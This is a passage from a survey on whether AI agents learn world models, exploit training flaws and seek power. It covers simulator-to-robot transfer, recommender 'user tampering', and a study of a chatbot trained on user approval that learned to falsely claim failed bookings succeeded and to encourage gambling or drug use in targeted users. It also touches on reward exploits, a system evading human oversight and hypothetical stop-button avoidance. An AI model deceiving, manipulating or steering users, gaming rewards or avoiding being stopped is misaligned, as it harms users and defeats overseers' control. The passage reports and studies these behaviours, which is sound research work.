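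Some recent theorems set a minimum on what an agent must know to do well. *General agents need world models* (Richens et al., 2025) shows that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, an observer can recover an approximate model of its environment from its choices. The model becomes more accurate as the agent performs better and as the goals it can achieve become more complex.

Such a recovery can work as follows. Suppose a vehicle sent down a certain aisle gets through with probability 0.7, and an observer wants to find this number by watching the agent. The observer gives the agent a goal that it can satisfy in either of two ways. It can commit to the vehicle getting through more than *k* times in ten attempts, or to it getting through at most *k* times. A perfect agent picks the likelier option, so it switches from "more than *k*" to "at most *k*" when *k* rises from 6 to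 7. This switch reveals the probability to within about a tenth, or to within about a hundredth if there are 100 attempts. An agent that often chose the less likely option would give a rougher estimate.

In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) find the theorem's class of goals unnatural and note that it has to be expressed in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. The theorem also requires an agent that accepts many different goals, whereas the scheduler has only one. Harwood et al. therefore ask how much a single optimal policy reveals about its environment when the only goal is to maximize one reward function.

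Harwood and colleagues show that an optimal policy gives exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits of information about an environment with *n* states and *m* actions. They assume that, before seeing the policy, an observer considers every set of transition probabilities equally likely. An agent that picks one fixed action in each state has *mⁿ* possible policies. Each policy is optimal in an equal share of environments, because swapping the effects of two actions in a state turns an environment where one is best into one where the other is best. Ties between policies are too rare to affect the result. Learning which policy is optimal therefore cuts the possibilities by a factor of *mⁿ*, which is *n* log₂ *m* bits. The result holds for any reward function over states that does not value them all equally, and for any discount factor between 0 and 1.

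With ten states and two actions, the policy contains ten bits, one for the choice of action in each state. A full description of the environment would take 180 separate probabilities. With the scheduler's roughly 17 million actions and a hypothetical warehouse of only a thousand states, the policy would contain 24,000 bits, and describing the environment would take about 17 trillion probabilities. An optimal policy for one goal can therefore show which action is best in each state but very little about what any action does.

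The calculation covers only optimal, deterministic policies that have no memory and observe the full state. Real warehouses do not come from a uniform distribution over all possible dynamics, although the result holds for any distribution that treats the actions alike. The number measures what an observer could infer from learning that the policy is optimal. It does not establish that the agent contains anything it could use to predict or plan, and Harwood and colleagues make no claim about what form such a model would take inside an agent.

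Both results concern the environment in which the agent is competent. If that environment is a simulated warehouse, even perfect performance on every goal implies only that the agent has a model of the simulated warehouse, not that it knows about the company, the power supply or an off switch that the simulator omits. But if an agent could achieve a wide range of goals in a real building, then by Richens and colleagues' theorem its choices would encode how the building works, to the extent that those goals depended on it.

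However, the theorems set only a minimum on what an agent knows, and it may know far more than its task requires. A language model running a toy warehouse, for example, has already learned from human text about companies, off switches and the training of AI systems, whether or not it uses this knowledge there. Pretraining reverses the order of learning that makes BoMAI's early episodes seem safe, because the agent has a detailed picture of the outside world before its first episode. Cohen expects developers to build many advanced agents on pretrained world models. Such an agent would already have a description of the Earth and its computers, so it would need much less additional information to specify the hypothesis that its reward comes from a memory cell than would an agent that had seen only chess boards.

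## Experiments with policies trained in simulators and used on real machines

Engineers often train a policy in one environment and run it in another, so there is experimental evidence about what carries over. Skills often carry over, but tricks that rely on a mistake in the training environment usually stop working outside it. The machine may still make the same movements even when the trick no longer works.

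### Exploiting a learned copy of Doom

In *World Models*, an early and much-cited paper, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent inside a learned copy of a level from the video game *Doom*. The player has to dodge fireballs shot by monsters across the room, and the reward is the number of time steps the player survives. A game lasts at most 2,100 steps, or about a minute, and the task counts as solved if the player survives more than 750 steps on average.

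Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 games of random play. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second learned to predict the next frame's 64 numbers and whether the player would die, given the current frame, the action and a memory of the game so far. This second network could then replace the game. A controller with only 1,088 parameters chose the actions. Ha and Schmidhuber used an evolutionary method to train the controller to survive as long as possible in the predicted game, then tested it in the actual game.

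In early runs, the controller found movements that kept the monsters from shooting or made fireballs vanish as they formed, neither of which works in *Doom*. The predicting network had learned from random play, so it was unreliable in situations that random play rarely reached, and some of its errors helped the player survive. The controller also received the network's internal memory, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to seeing inside the game engine.

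The researchers made the model harder to exploit by raising its "temperature", which controls how random its predictions are. The network gives probabilities for several kinds of next frame, such as one where a monster shoots and one where it doesn't, and the program picks one at random. In the usual formula, a temperature of τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales them to add up to one. If the network gives shooting a probability of 10 per cent, the monster shoots 10 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, about 1.2 per cent at 0.5, about one time in 3.5 billion at 0.1, and about 13 per cent at 1.15. Higher temperatures also make the fireballs' paths less predictable.

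The table gives the average number of steps survived. The number after each ± shows how much the scores varied.

| Temperature in training | Score in the learned model | Score in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

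At the two lowest temperatures, the controller almost always survived to the end in the model but did slightly worse than random play in the game. At a temperature of 1.15, the model was harder than the game, and the controller scored higher in the game than in training. At 1.30, the model was so hard that the controller learned less.

The low-temperature scores are weaker evidence of exploitation than they look. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the model never shoot, whatever the player does, so every policy survives and training cannot favour one that dodges. Only in the early runs did the controller exploit a flaw in the model, by moving in ways that put out the fireballs. In both cases, a high score in the model is little evidence of how well the controller would do in the game.

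An exploit of this kind stops earning reward when the error it depends on is gone. For example, if a warehouse simulator wrongly lets vehicles drive through each other, a scheduler trained in it might send them all down the shortest aisle. In a real building this would cause a traffic jam, and the company would notice. But if the simulator's mistake is that pickers never get tired, the scheduler might learn to give the fastest picker all the longest walks, which could keep real deliveries high for weeks while wearing the picker out. The failure of the *Doom* exploits is therefore reassuring only about exploits that stop earning reward in the real world.

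### The same problem on robots

*Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) describes a case similar to the *Doom* one, but with a physical robot. Researchers used a learned model to train a policy that would make a Unitree G1 humanoid pick up a box. The policy learned to move the robot's hand into a lifting pose, which led the model to predict that the box would jump into its grasp. The real robot could adopt the pose, but a real box would not jump into its hand. The researchers ran the policy on the robot and used recordings of the results to correct the model. The error did no harm in a laboratory, but it shows that a policy can act on a false prediction while controlling a real machine.

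Ordinary checks can miss such errors because engineers usually compare a model's predictions with recordings of normal behaviour. A policy in training instead tries a huge number of actions and keeps those with the highest predicted reward, which favours actions whose results the model overestimates. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) therefore recommends testing whether a policy can exploit a model before relying on the model for training.

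Learned models also tend to be too optimistic. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared the success rates that world models predicted for four robot policies with the policies' success rates in a conventional simulator. The baseline model often showed a completed task when the robot had failed to grasp the object. Based on a line fitted to its predictions, a policy that never succeeded would appear to succeed about 9 per cent of the time. The paper's improved model cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that learned models also made tasks look easier than they were on a real robot, though it ran each policy there only five times per task.

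One response, used in *HaWMPO* (2026), is to score how likely each stretch of predicted video is to be false and give the worst stretches less weight in training. This may remove many exploits, but it depends on detecting the false predictions.

Exploits also occur outside learned models. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of AI systems surprising their developers, including one in which a system got around human oversight of a physical manipulation task. The collection shows that such behaviour occurs in several branches of machine learning, but not how common it is, because they chose the accounts for being surprising.

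### How a drone's skills left the simulator

Engineers have several ways to help skills transfer. They can randomize the simulator, for example by changing friction, weight or sensor noise between episodes, in the hope that the real machine's properties will fall within the range the policy has trained on. Raising the temperature in the *Doom* model had a similar effect. They can also give the simulated machine the same sensors, delays and motor limits as the real one, or run the real machine briefly, measure the simulator's errors and continue training in a corrected version. By the simulation lemma, reducing these errors also reduces the maximum gap between a policy's score in the simulator and its score on the real machine.

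Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues relied mainly on matching and correction to build Swift, a drone that beat human champions (*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, 2023). Swift's policy receives 31 numbers. Fifteen give the drone's position, velocity and orientation, twelve locate the corners of the next gate, and four repeat the previous command. The policy outputs four numbers, which set the drone's total thrust and its rotation rate about each of three axes. Training rewards the policy for approaching the next gate, keeping the gate in the camera's view and flying smoothly, and penalizes crashes.

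The simulator modelled the battery and the software that turns commands into motor signals, and it predicted those signals to within 1 per cent. Kaufmann and colleagues trained the policy for 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. They then flew the real drone for about 50 seconds while cameras around the track measured its exact position. They used the differences between the real flight data and the simulation to correct the simulated motion and sensor errors, and trained the policy for another 20 million steps.

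Swift raced three human champions on a 75-metre track with seven gates. It won five of nine races against one, four of seven against another and six of nine against the third. It also set the fastest race time, half a second ahead of the best human time. The humans had a week to practise on the track.

In simulated comparisons, a policy trained with randomization but without the real data could not finish a single lap when the test included realistic aerodynamics or sensor errors. It did better when given the same data on sensor errors as Swift, but only Swift's method finished reliably. These comparisons tested one form of randomization on one demanding task, so they do not show that randomization fails in general, but randomization can only vary what the simulator represents.

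Swift's skill was also narrow. Its vision system relied on the track looking much as it had in training, so a change in lighting could make it fail. Swift also had no training in recovering from a crash, whereas human pilots can often keep flying after one.

Collisions with the opponent accounted for four of Swift's ten defeats, although none of the policy's 31 inputs represents the other drone. Swift tried to fly as fast as possible whether it was ahead or behind, and it would have chosen the same commands in the same position on an empty track. Because it could knock a rival out of the air without representing one, the collisions are evidence of real-world influence but not of power-seeking.

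### From one virtual world to another

Some of the most impressive recent results show transfer between virtual worlds. Ha and Schmidhuber's experiment is also a case of this, because its "actual" environment was a video game.

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained an agent called Dreamer 4 to play *Minecraft*, a game in which players gather materials and make tools. At each step, the agent chooses which of 23 keys to press and one of 121 mouse movements, which gives about a billion combinations. Its world model learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. The agent first learned to imitate the players, then practised inside the model without playing the real game. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) described an earlier version that found diamonds by learning in the game itself over the course of 100 million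 steps.

Hafner and colleagues then ran Dreamer 4 in the actual game for 1,000 one-hour episodes. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90 per cent of them and an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent, and it found a diamond in 0.7 per cent. The diamonds are notable because finding one takes over 20,000 actions, although experienced humans usually find one in about 20 minutes.

The training rewarded Dreamer 4 for staying close to the behavior it had learned by imitating human players, which probably also kept it away from situations the model predicted poorly. The model still made mistakes when a person played inside it in a separate test. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, but the items they carried sometimes changed without explanation. Hafner and colleagues also trained a world model on robot videos and let people steer the imagined robot, but did not use the model to control a physical robot.

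Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent built on Gemini, the company's language model, which can also interpret images. The agent writes text that other software converts into mouse movements, clicks and presses of 96 keys. It learned mostly from recordings of people playing commercial video games, then practiced in those games, earning reward for completing tasks. Much of its knowledge, however, came from Gemini's pretraining.

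DeepMind tested the agent in games it had not trained on. In *Minecraft*, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for its predecessor. But Gemini already contained a good deal of information about *Minecraft*, so this was not a pure test of transfer. *ASKA*, a recent Viking survival game, was a better test of unfamiliar surroundings. The agent's success rate there was more than ten percentage points higher than its predecessor's. The agent could also find its way to named places in realistic scenes generated by Genie 3, another DeepMind system, but DeepMind gave only examples of this, not a success rate.

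Two Gemini models with general knowledge but no training on gameplay completed only 3.2 and 7.0 per cent of tasks in the training environments. The finished agent combined gameplay skills with knowledge of the world outside games and kept most of Gemini's ability to reason and converse. DeepMind hopes such skills will eventually transfer to robots, but these tests took place entirely on screens.

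### From a model to a physical robot

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) tested a planner on real robot arms. They first trained a network to fill in missing parts of more than a million hours of internet video. They then trained a second network on under 62 hours of robot video to predict what the camera would show after each movement of the arm. The robot video was not labeled with the task or whether the robot had succeeded.

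Each action consisted of seven numbers specifying changes in the gripper's position, orientation and opening. The researchers limited each movement to about 13 centimetres. To set a goal, they gave the planner a photograph of the desired result. The planner tried many possible actions in its model and chose one whose predicted result was closest to the photograph, as measured by the network's internal descriptions of the two images. After the arm moved, the planner took a new picture and repeated the search.

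The researchers tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, running each task ten times in each laboratory. It always reached the target position. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 per cent of trials, and a box in 65 per cent. A rival policy trained to imitate robot demonstrations succeeded in 15 per cent of trials with the cup and 10 per cent with the box. But the researchers had to try several camera positions to find one that worked well, and for the pick-and-place tasks they supplied photographs of two intermediate stages. Errors also accumulate when the model predicts many steps ahead, which makes long plans unreliable.

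By 2026, researchers had moved from planning with learned models to training robot policies inside them. *World-Gymnast* (2026) found that on three of four tasks, policies trained in a learned model succeeded more often on a real robot than policies trained in a conventional simulator. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), a policy first learned by imitating demonstrations. Feedback from a world model then raised its average success on four real-robot tasks from 43.4 to 75.1 per cent.

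The quality of the world model affects how well a policy works on a real robot. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) used two different world models to improve the same starting policies. On four real tasks, the policies improved with the model whose predictions followed the robot's commands more faithfully succeeded 12 to 24 percentage points more often than the others. Each success rate came from only 25 trials, so a difference of 12 points is three successes, but these policies did better on all four tasks. *WorldSample* (2026) combined imagined practice with training on real hardware, which raised average success on five tasks from 56 to 82 per cent.

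*Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) describes using rewards to train a reasoning model, an AI model that works through a problem before answering, to operate robots. The model combined broad knowledge with practice in simulation. Its success on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, rose from 1.6 to 74.4 per cent. Partway through training, it solved 39 per cent of a set of longer tasks it had not yet practised, up from 0.4 per cent before training. The researchers report that its skills also transferred to a different robot and to the real world. This project is closer than Swift to the case that worries safety researchers, because the agent may understand far more about its surroundings than the simulator represents.

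### Testing whether power-seeking transfers

The experiments described here measured how long agents survived, how fast they flew and how often they completed tasks, but none measured power-seeking. Some of the behaviour resembles power-seeking, but there are simpler explanations. The *Doom* agent tried to stay alive because survival was its reward. Dreamer 4 collected wood and iron before looking for diamonds, but a fixed sequence of prompts specified which item to get next, and training rewarded it for collecting the intermediate items. Swift kept the next gate in view, which gave it useful information, but its designers rewarded that directly. None of these agents had to discover for itself that survival, resources or information would help with some other goal.

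A better experiment would offer an agent something useful for many goals without rewarding the agent for having it. Suppose researchers train a delivery robot in simulated buildings. At the start of each run, it sees someone open a door with an object, such as a key or a badge. It then passes a copy of the object before learning which room its parcel is for. Picking up the copy takes ten seconds and earns no reward. The doors are locked in half of the buildings and open in the other half. If the robot takes the object mainly when the doors are locked, its choice depends on the options the object gives it. The researchers could repeat the training with robots that clean or patrol, because instrumental convergence is a claim about many goals.

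The researchers would then freeze each policy and test it in a real building, using an object that never appeared in the simulator, such as a plastic access card. Suppose a robot takes the card in 80 of 100 runs when the doors are locked. If it also takes the card in 75 of 100 runs when the doors are open, it has probably learned a habit of picking things up. If it takes the card in only 5 of the open-door runs, the tendency to gain options has probably transferred. If it ignores the card in both cases, the tendency may not have transferred, or the robot may not have recognized what the card does. A separate test could check whether it can use the card when told to. The researchers would need more than the 10 or 25 trials common in robot studies, because a small difference could easily be due to chance.

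Taking a card that opens doors falls far short of resisting human control. The researchers could test for such resistance by adding a stop button that was absent from the simulator. One person would press it whenever they reached the robot, while another would approach in the same way but never press it. If the robot learned during a run to avoid only the first person, even when this delayed its current delivery, that would be evidence that it was protecting its ability to act. The researchers would also need to run a version in which being stopped did not affect later deliveries, to check that the robot was not just avoiding an unfamiliar interruption.

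## Experiments with few actions and real feedback

The robots and game-playing agents learned mostly in simulators. Training on real-world results can reward a device or program for using things its designers never considered. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an experiment that was meant to produce a steady electrical signal but sometimes produced a radio receiver.

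### A circuit that became a radio

Layzell built a circuit board with a grid of electronic switches that a computer could open and close to connect components in different ways. For this experiment he plugged in ten transistors. An evolutionary algorithm generated switch settings, tried each one on the board and bred new settings from those that scored best. It could change only the switches, and the scores came from the output of the physical circuit.

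The task was to make an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls regularly, that ran at 25,000 cycles per second. Engineers normally use a capacitor to set the timing, but Layzell wanted a circuit without one. Oscillation was so unlikely to arise by chance that he also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was only noise. Circuits scored higher if their frequency was close to the target and stayed constant over 20 samples taken within two milliseconds.

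Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1 per cent of the target frequency. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably, by amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. These signals happened to be steady enough over two milliseconds to earn a high score. The metal tracks on the circuit board, joined to an open switch, acted as an aerial, although nobody had given the circuits one.

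Some of the true oscillators also depended on their surroundings, and stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In earlier experiments, circuits had come to depend on the oscilloscope that Layzell used to measure them. The evolutionary algorithm had no variable for this equipment and didn't need one, because each circuit's score already reflected the equipment's effects, just as a chess program's results could reflect how much memory it had taken from other programs.

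Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not, in practice, have produced the radio. A programmer has to specify how each stimulus affects each sensor, and includes only the parts of the environment that seem relevant. Simulated circuits could have picked up radio waves only if someone had thought to simulate radio waves. They simulated their oscillators with all the stray electrical effects they expected, and the simulated circuits failed to oscillate.

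In *Sensor Evolution in Artificial Systems*, Taylor (2003) proposed a model intended to let artificial organisms evolve ways of sensing that the designer had not provided. But according to *Metasensor* (2024), sensor evolution in robotics still often means choosing from the designer's library of sensors.

Retraining the warehouse scheduler on real pick rates could let it exploit unmodelled effects in the same way. However, the evolved circuits were fragile, and replacing a typical oscillator's transistors with nominally identical ones changed its frequency by as much as 30 per cent. The radio circuits also used their surroundings without changing them. They are therefore evidence that training can exploit unmodelled parts of the world, but not that a simple agent can have large effects on it.

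### Users who become easier to predict

A recommender system chooses which items to show people, or in what order. It can't write an article or send anyone a message, but its choices affect what people read, and their responses become the data for its next round of training.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study how this loop can go wrong. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behaviour. If a company scores a news recommender on how accurately it predicts clicks, the score can rise because the predictions improve or because the users become easier to predict. The users' interests might narrow, for example, or the least predictable users might leave. Such shifts are not always bad. A good collision warning changes its own data because the drivers it warns have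 fewer crashes.

They distinguish three things that people often confuse. An incentive is "present" if some behaviour would improve the score. It is "revealed" to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would come to behave that way more often than by chance. The learner "pursues" the incentive if it actually does so. A recommender can therefore change its users, and even score better as a result, without having learned to change them.

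To test when an incentive is revealed, Krueger and colleagues had an agent play a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 1/2 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next. Always cooperating scores 0 per round, and always defecting scores −1/2. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so the agent was supposed to ignore the next round and defect. With ordinary training, it almost always defected.

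They then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, agents often learned to cooperate. A habitual cooperator scores higher than a habitual defector because its previous cooperation raises its current reward, so the replacement step can favour cooperators even though each learner is trained to maximize only its current reward. One form of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action, also failed the test without the replacement step. This happened in 10 of 30 runs, and only from a specially chosen starting point.

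Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a user an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Each recommender learned only to predict the next click. Adding the replacement step made predictions improve faster, but also made users' interests change faster and further. This extra change appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate.

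The researchers programmed the changes in users themselves, so the experiment can't show how much real people change. Its more useful result is that the selection method matters even when the score stays the same. A company that tests several versions of a recommender on live users and keeps the best one is adding its own replacement step, perhaps without thinking of it as training.

### Polarizing a simulated reader

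In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) object that the algorithms Krueger and colleagues used do not represent the state of the art in recommendation. They consider recommenders that learn to maximize clicks over a long series of recommendations. They call it "user tampering" when such a system manipulates people's opinions to get more engagement later.

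They give the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, whereas Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The recommender records only clicks, so it can't tell them apart, even though Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Its later rewards therefore depend partly on opinions it has no variable for. If its recommendations also affect those opinions, it can raise its reward by changing them.

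In their simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to one reader, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It gets a reward of 1 for each click, and its only inputs are how many articles it has recommended from each source and how many the reader has clicked. The "strong left" reader starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Each article recommended from the opposing side raises a partisan reader's chance of clicking on articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 75 per cent.

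Suppose each opposing article multiplies that chance by 1.2. Thirty left-wing articles would get about 12 clicks from the strong-left reader if nothing changed. Showing four right-wing articles first would lose a few clicks but raise the chance to its maximum, and the 26 left-wing articles after them would bring the expected total to about 20.

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a recommender with Q-learning on five such readers. It learned to identify which side a reader was on, then recommend mostly articles from the other side, and in the second half of the session recommend articles the reader now favoured more strongly. It did the same with partisan readers who were not in its training. It recommended mostly centrist articles to the centrist, whose preferences it could not change.

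This is stronger evidence of pursuit than a change in users alone, because the recommender made choices that increased its reward only through that change. Kasirzadeh and Evans define the exploitation of user tampering in a similar way. They compare the learned policy with the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations could not affect later preferences. If the two policies ever recommend different things, the recommender exploits user tampering. This definition is broad enough to include a recommender that varies its articles to avoid boring people.

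The result depends on the rule that opposing articles make readers more partisan. Kasirzadeh and Evans based the rule on social media research, but they chose a greatly simplified version and let the recommender exploit it. They also found that a crude policy that picked sources at random for ten articles and then stuck with the most successful one earned similar rewards. This concerns them because training repeatedly settled on the manipulative policy anyway. But the crude policy also shows partisan readers about three opposing articles by chance, so it gets some of the same benefit.

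Even the manipulative recommender was not seeking power in the sense of gaining more options, because a more partisan reader helps it get clicks but would be of little use for most other goals.

### Chatbots rewarded for approval

A chatbot has far more possible outputs than a recommender, but in an ordinary conversation they are all words addressed to one person. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what a chatbot might learn if a company trained it on its users' approval, such as thumbs-up ratings.

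The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model that its developer had already trained to avoid harmful answers. Other language models played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers collected new conversations with the chatbot, then trained it to imitate the best-rated sixteenth and avoid the worst-rated sixteenth.

The chatbot learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In one setting, users asked it to book a flight, a hotel or a ticket, but the booking tool always returned an error that the users couldn't see. Users gave low ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another, users described problems such as gambling or drug use, and the chatbot learned to encourage the behaviour because users rated those replies highly.

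Most people would not reward a chatbot for this, so the researchers reduced the share of users who did to as little as 2 per cent. The chatbot learned to encourage those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. It could tell them apart because their profiles described their personalities. In a version without those descriptions, it learned to use their favourite colour instead. With 2 per cent of users susceptible and no way to identify them, encouraging everyone would have increased the chatbot's total reward only if the gain from each susceptible user was more than 49 times the loss from each of the others.

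A coarser state representation, with less information in the chatbot's initial input, made such targeting less accurate but did not stop it. Williams and colleagues tested this by giving both kinds of user identical profiles and opening messages, so the chatbot could distinguish them only by how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 per cent of those with others.

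The researchers tried to fix the problem, with mixed results. Adding standard safety examples did little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying that bookings had succeeded, but it talked users out of booking more often, which is harder to detect. The trained models often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

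The experiment used only simulated users, and some of them were unrealistic. In one setting, users who took the chatbot's harmful advice had a good experience and then gave higher ratings. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues that found similar effects with human evaluators in lower-stakes tasks. That study makes the basic mechanism more credible, but it doesn't establish how often a deployed chatbot would learn to manipulate its users.

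These experiments also provide little evidence of long-term planning. Most conversations lasted one or two turns, and training on conversations of up to ten turns did not increase harmful behaviour much. The researchers attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. When they let the chatbot write out its reasoning, it usually justified the harmful reply as good for the user, sometimes while planning to deceive them. This reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply, so it is weak evidence about what the chatbot was pursuing.

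### Reordering a real feed

Field experiments can show whether a recommender's few actions affect real people. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes one conducted on X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 US election campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that rearranged their feed before they saw it. A language model identified political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices.

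The study lasted ten days, with no changes to feeds for the first three, and 1,256 people completed it. In one experiment, with 727 participants, the extension moved all such posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group, who could still scroll to them. In the other, with 529 participants, it added about 11 such posts a day to the treated group's feeds. The first experiment is the better test of ordering alone because the second inserted posts from other participants' feeds.

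Before and after the study, participants rated their feelings towards supporters of the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| Experiment | Change in exposure to hostile posts | Effect on warmth towards the other party | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts moved down | −91.2 per cent | +2.11 degrees | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| Hostile posts added | +23.1 per cent | −2.48 degrees | −4.79 to −0.17 |

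The effects are small, and both intervals come close to zero. But Piccardi and colleagues calculate that each effect, produced in one week, is about as large as the change in American partisan feeling over three years or slightly more. Moving hostile posts down also reduced anger by about 5 points and sadness by about 4 on 100-point scales in surveys within the feed, but these reductions had disappeared by the final survey. About three-quarters of participants said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience.

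The sample limits how far the result generalizes. The researchers recruited Democrats and Republicans whose feeds were at least 5 per cent political and asked them to use X only through a web browser. Earlier experiments on other platforms gave mixed results. During the 2020 election, large studies on Facebook and Instagram found no evidence that switching to a chronological feed affected polarization. Experiments that showed people more content from the opposing side sometimes increased polarization and sometimes reduced it. This also makes the rule in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation less certain.

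None of this shows that X's own recommender pursues polarization, because Piccardi and colleagues chose the new order themselves and their software did not learn from participants' feelings. Their engagement data give only limited support for the idea that a recommender would learn to polarize people. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, so a system that maximizes engagement may already be promoting hostile political posts along with other political posts. But hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, and changing people's exposure to them had no statistically significant effect on reposts, likes or time spent on the site.

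If making people angrier at the other party does not lead them to click more, training on clicks would not reward it. The study may have been too small to settle whether it does, because the differences in engagement mostly went in the expected direction. For example, the repost rate was 1.07 per cent among people who saw more hostile posts, compared with 0.52 per cent in the control group. To find evidence of pursuit, researchers would have to show that a recommender chose certain posts because of how they would change people's later behaviour. They could, for example, train a second version that could not benefit from such changes and compare the two.

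### Logged data and live responses

How a company trains its recommender affects whether the recommender could learn to influence its users. Suppose the company fits a policy once to a log of past recommendations and clicks, then freezes it. The policy can still change its users, but those changes don't affect its training, which has already ended. If the company trained it only to predict the next click, training also didn't reward it for influencing later clicks.

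Training on a log is not always a safe substitute for live training, though. The log contains real people's responses to an earlier recommender, and if it covers the same people for months, it may contain evidence that certain articles led to more clicks later. A program that learns to maximize long-term clicks could learn a manipulative strategy from those records without interacting with a user. Krueger and colleagues describe training on past data as a common but "potentially brittle" way to hide incentives to manipulate users, because people who don't know that the procedure hides these incentives may later change it.

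Updating the policy on live responses creates a feedback loop in which the recommender changes its users and the company then trains it on data from the changed users. Training on simulated users can create a similar loop, but only for changes that someone has programmed into the simulation. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender could exploit polarization because they had programmed their simulated users to polarize. If the simulated users' opinions had never changed, the recommender would have gained nothing by recommending opposing articles to partisans, although the same policy might still have polarized real readers by accident.

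One possible remedy is to model what each person wants at the start and reward the recommender for the clicks this model predicts, whatever the person does later. Changing what people want would then not increase the recommender's reward. But people's interests also change for their own reasons, and Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that someone who became interested in politics would keep getting a feed suited to their old interests.

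The same loop could occur with the warehouse scheduler. Suppose five pickers each handle 120 order lines an hour and five others each handle 80, for an average of 100. One version of the scheduler keeps sending the slower pickers to the coldest aisle, and two of them resign. If their replacements each handle 100 lines, the average rises to 104. A company that compared versions by pick rate each month would probably keep this one.

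As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which would rotate the versions between warehouses so that no version consistently benefited from the staff changes it had caused. Context swapping largely worked in the game against the agent's own past move, but it failed in their toy news recommender, where the separate groups of users had grown so different that a policy suited to one no longer suited another.

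## Experiments with language models in artificial exercises

Agents built on language models start every exercise with knowledge of the world from pretraining on human text. They act by producing text, including computer code and commands to other software. By contrast, the warehouse scheduler knows only about locations and orders, and a recommender can do little more than choose from a list.

Suppose a language model schedules a toy warehouse with four imaginary pickers who never tire. This warehouse may be cruder than the simulator that trained the original scheduler, but the model could just as easily send the instruction "send picker 3 to zone 2" to a real foreman. Similarly, an email tool takes the same commands whether or not anybody receives the email. The agent keeps its full knowledge and action set in the simplified exercise, so a habit it picks up there could apply elsewhere without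 anyone adding a variable or an action.

### Power and harm in text games

MACHIAVELLI, a test that Pan, Chan and colleagues published in 2023, was an early attempt to measure power-seeking in agents that read text. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a set of 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes. The agent reads each scene and picks from a list of actions. Labels record whether an action breaks an ethical rule, for example by deceiving or stealing, and whether it reduces other characters' well-being. They also record four types of power: physical energy, money, influence over others' well-being, and social influence. An agent's power score is the sum of these over a whole game, averaged over several games.

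Mujtaba and colleagues trained new agents on ten of the games, one agent per game, for 50,000 steps each. The agents used a pretrained language network to encode the text, but they learned which choices to make by playing for points. The table gives points as a percentage of those available, and scales the other scores so that an agent choosing at random gets 100.

| Agent | Points | Power | Ethical violations |
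|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 164 | 162 |
| Trained for points, with a penalty for harmful choices | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| Llama 2, a language model with no training on the game | 12.8 | 101 | 104 |

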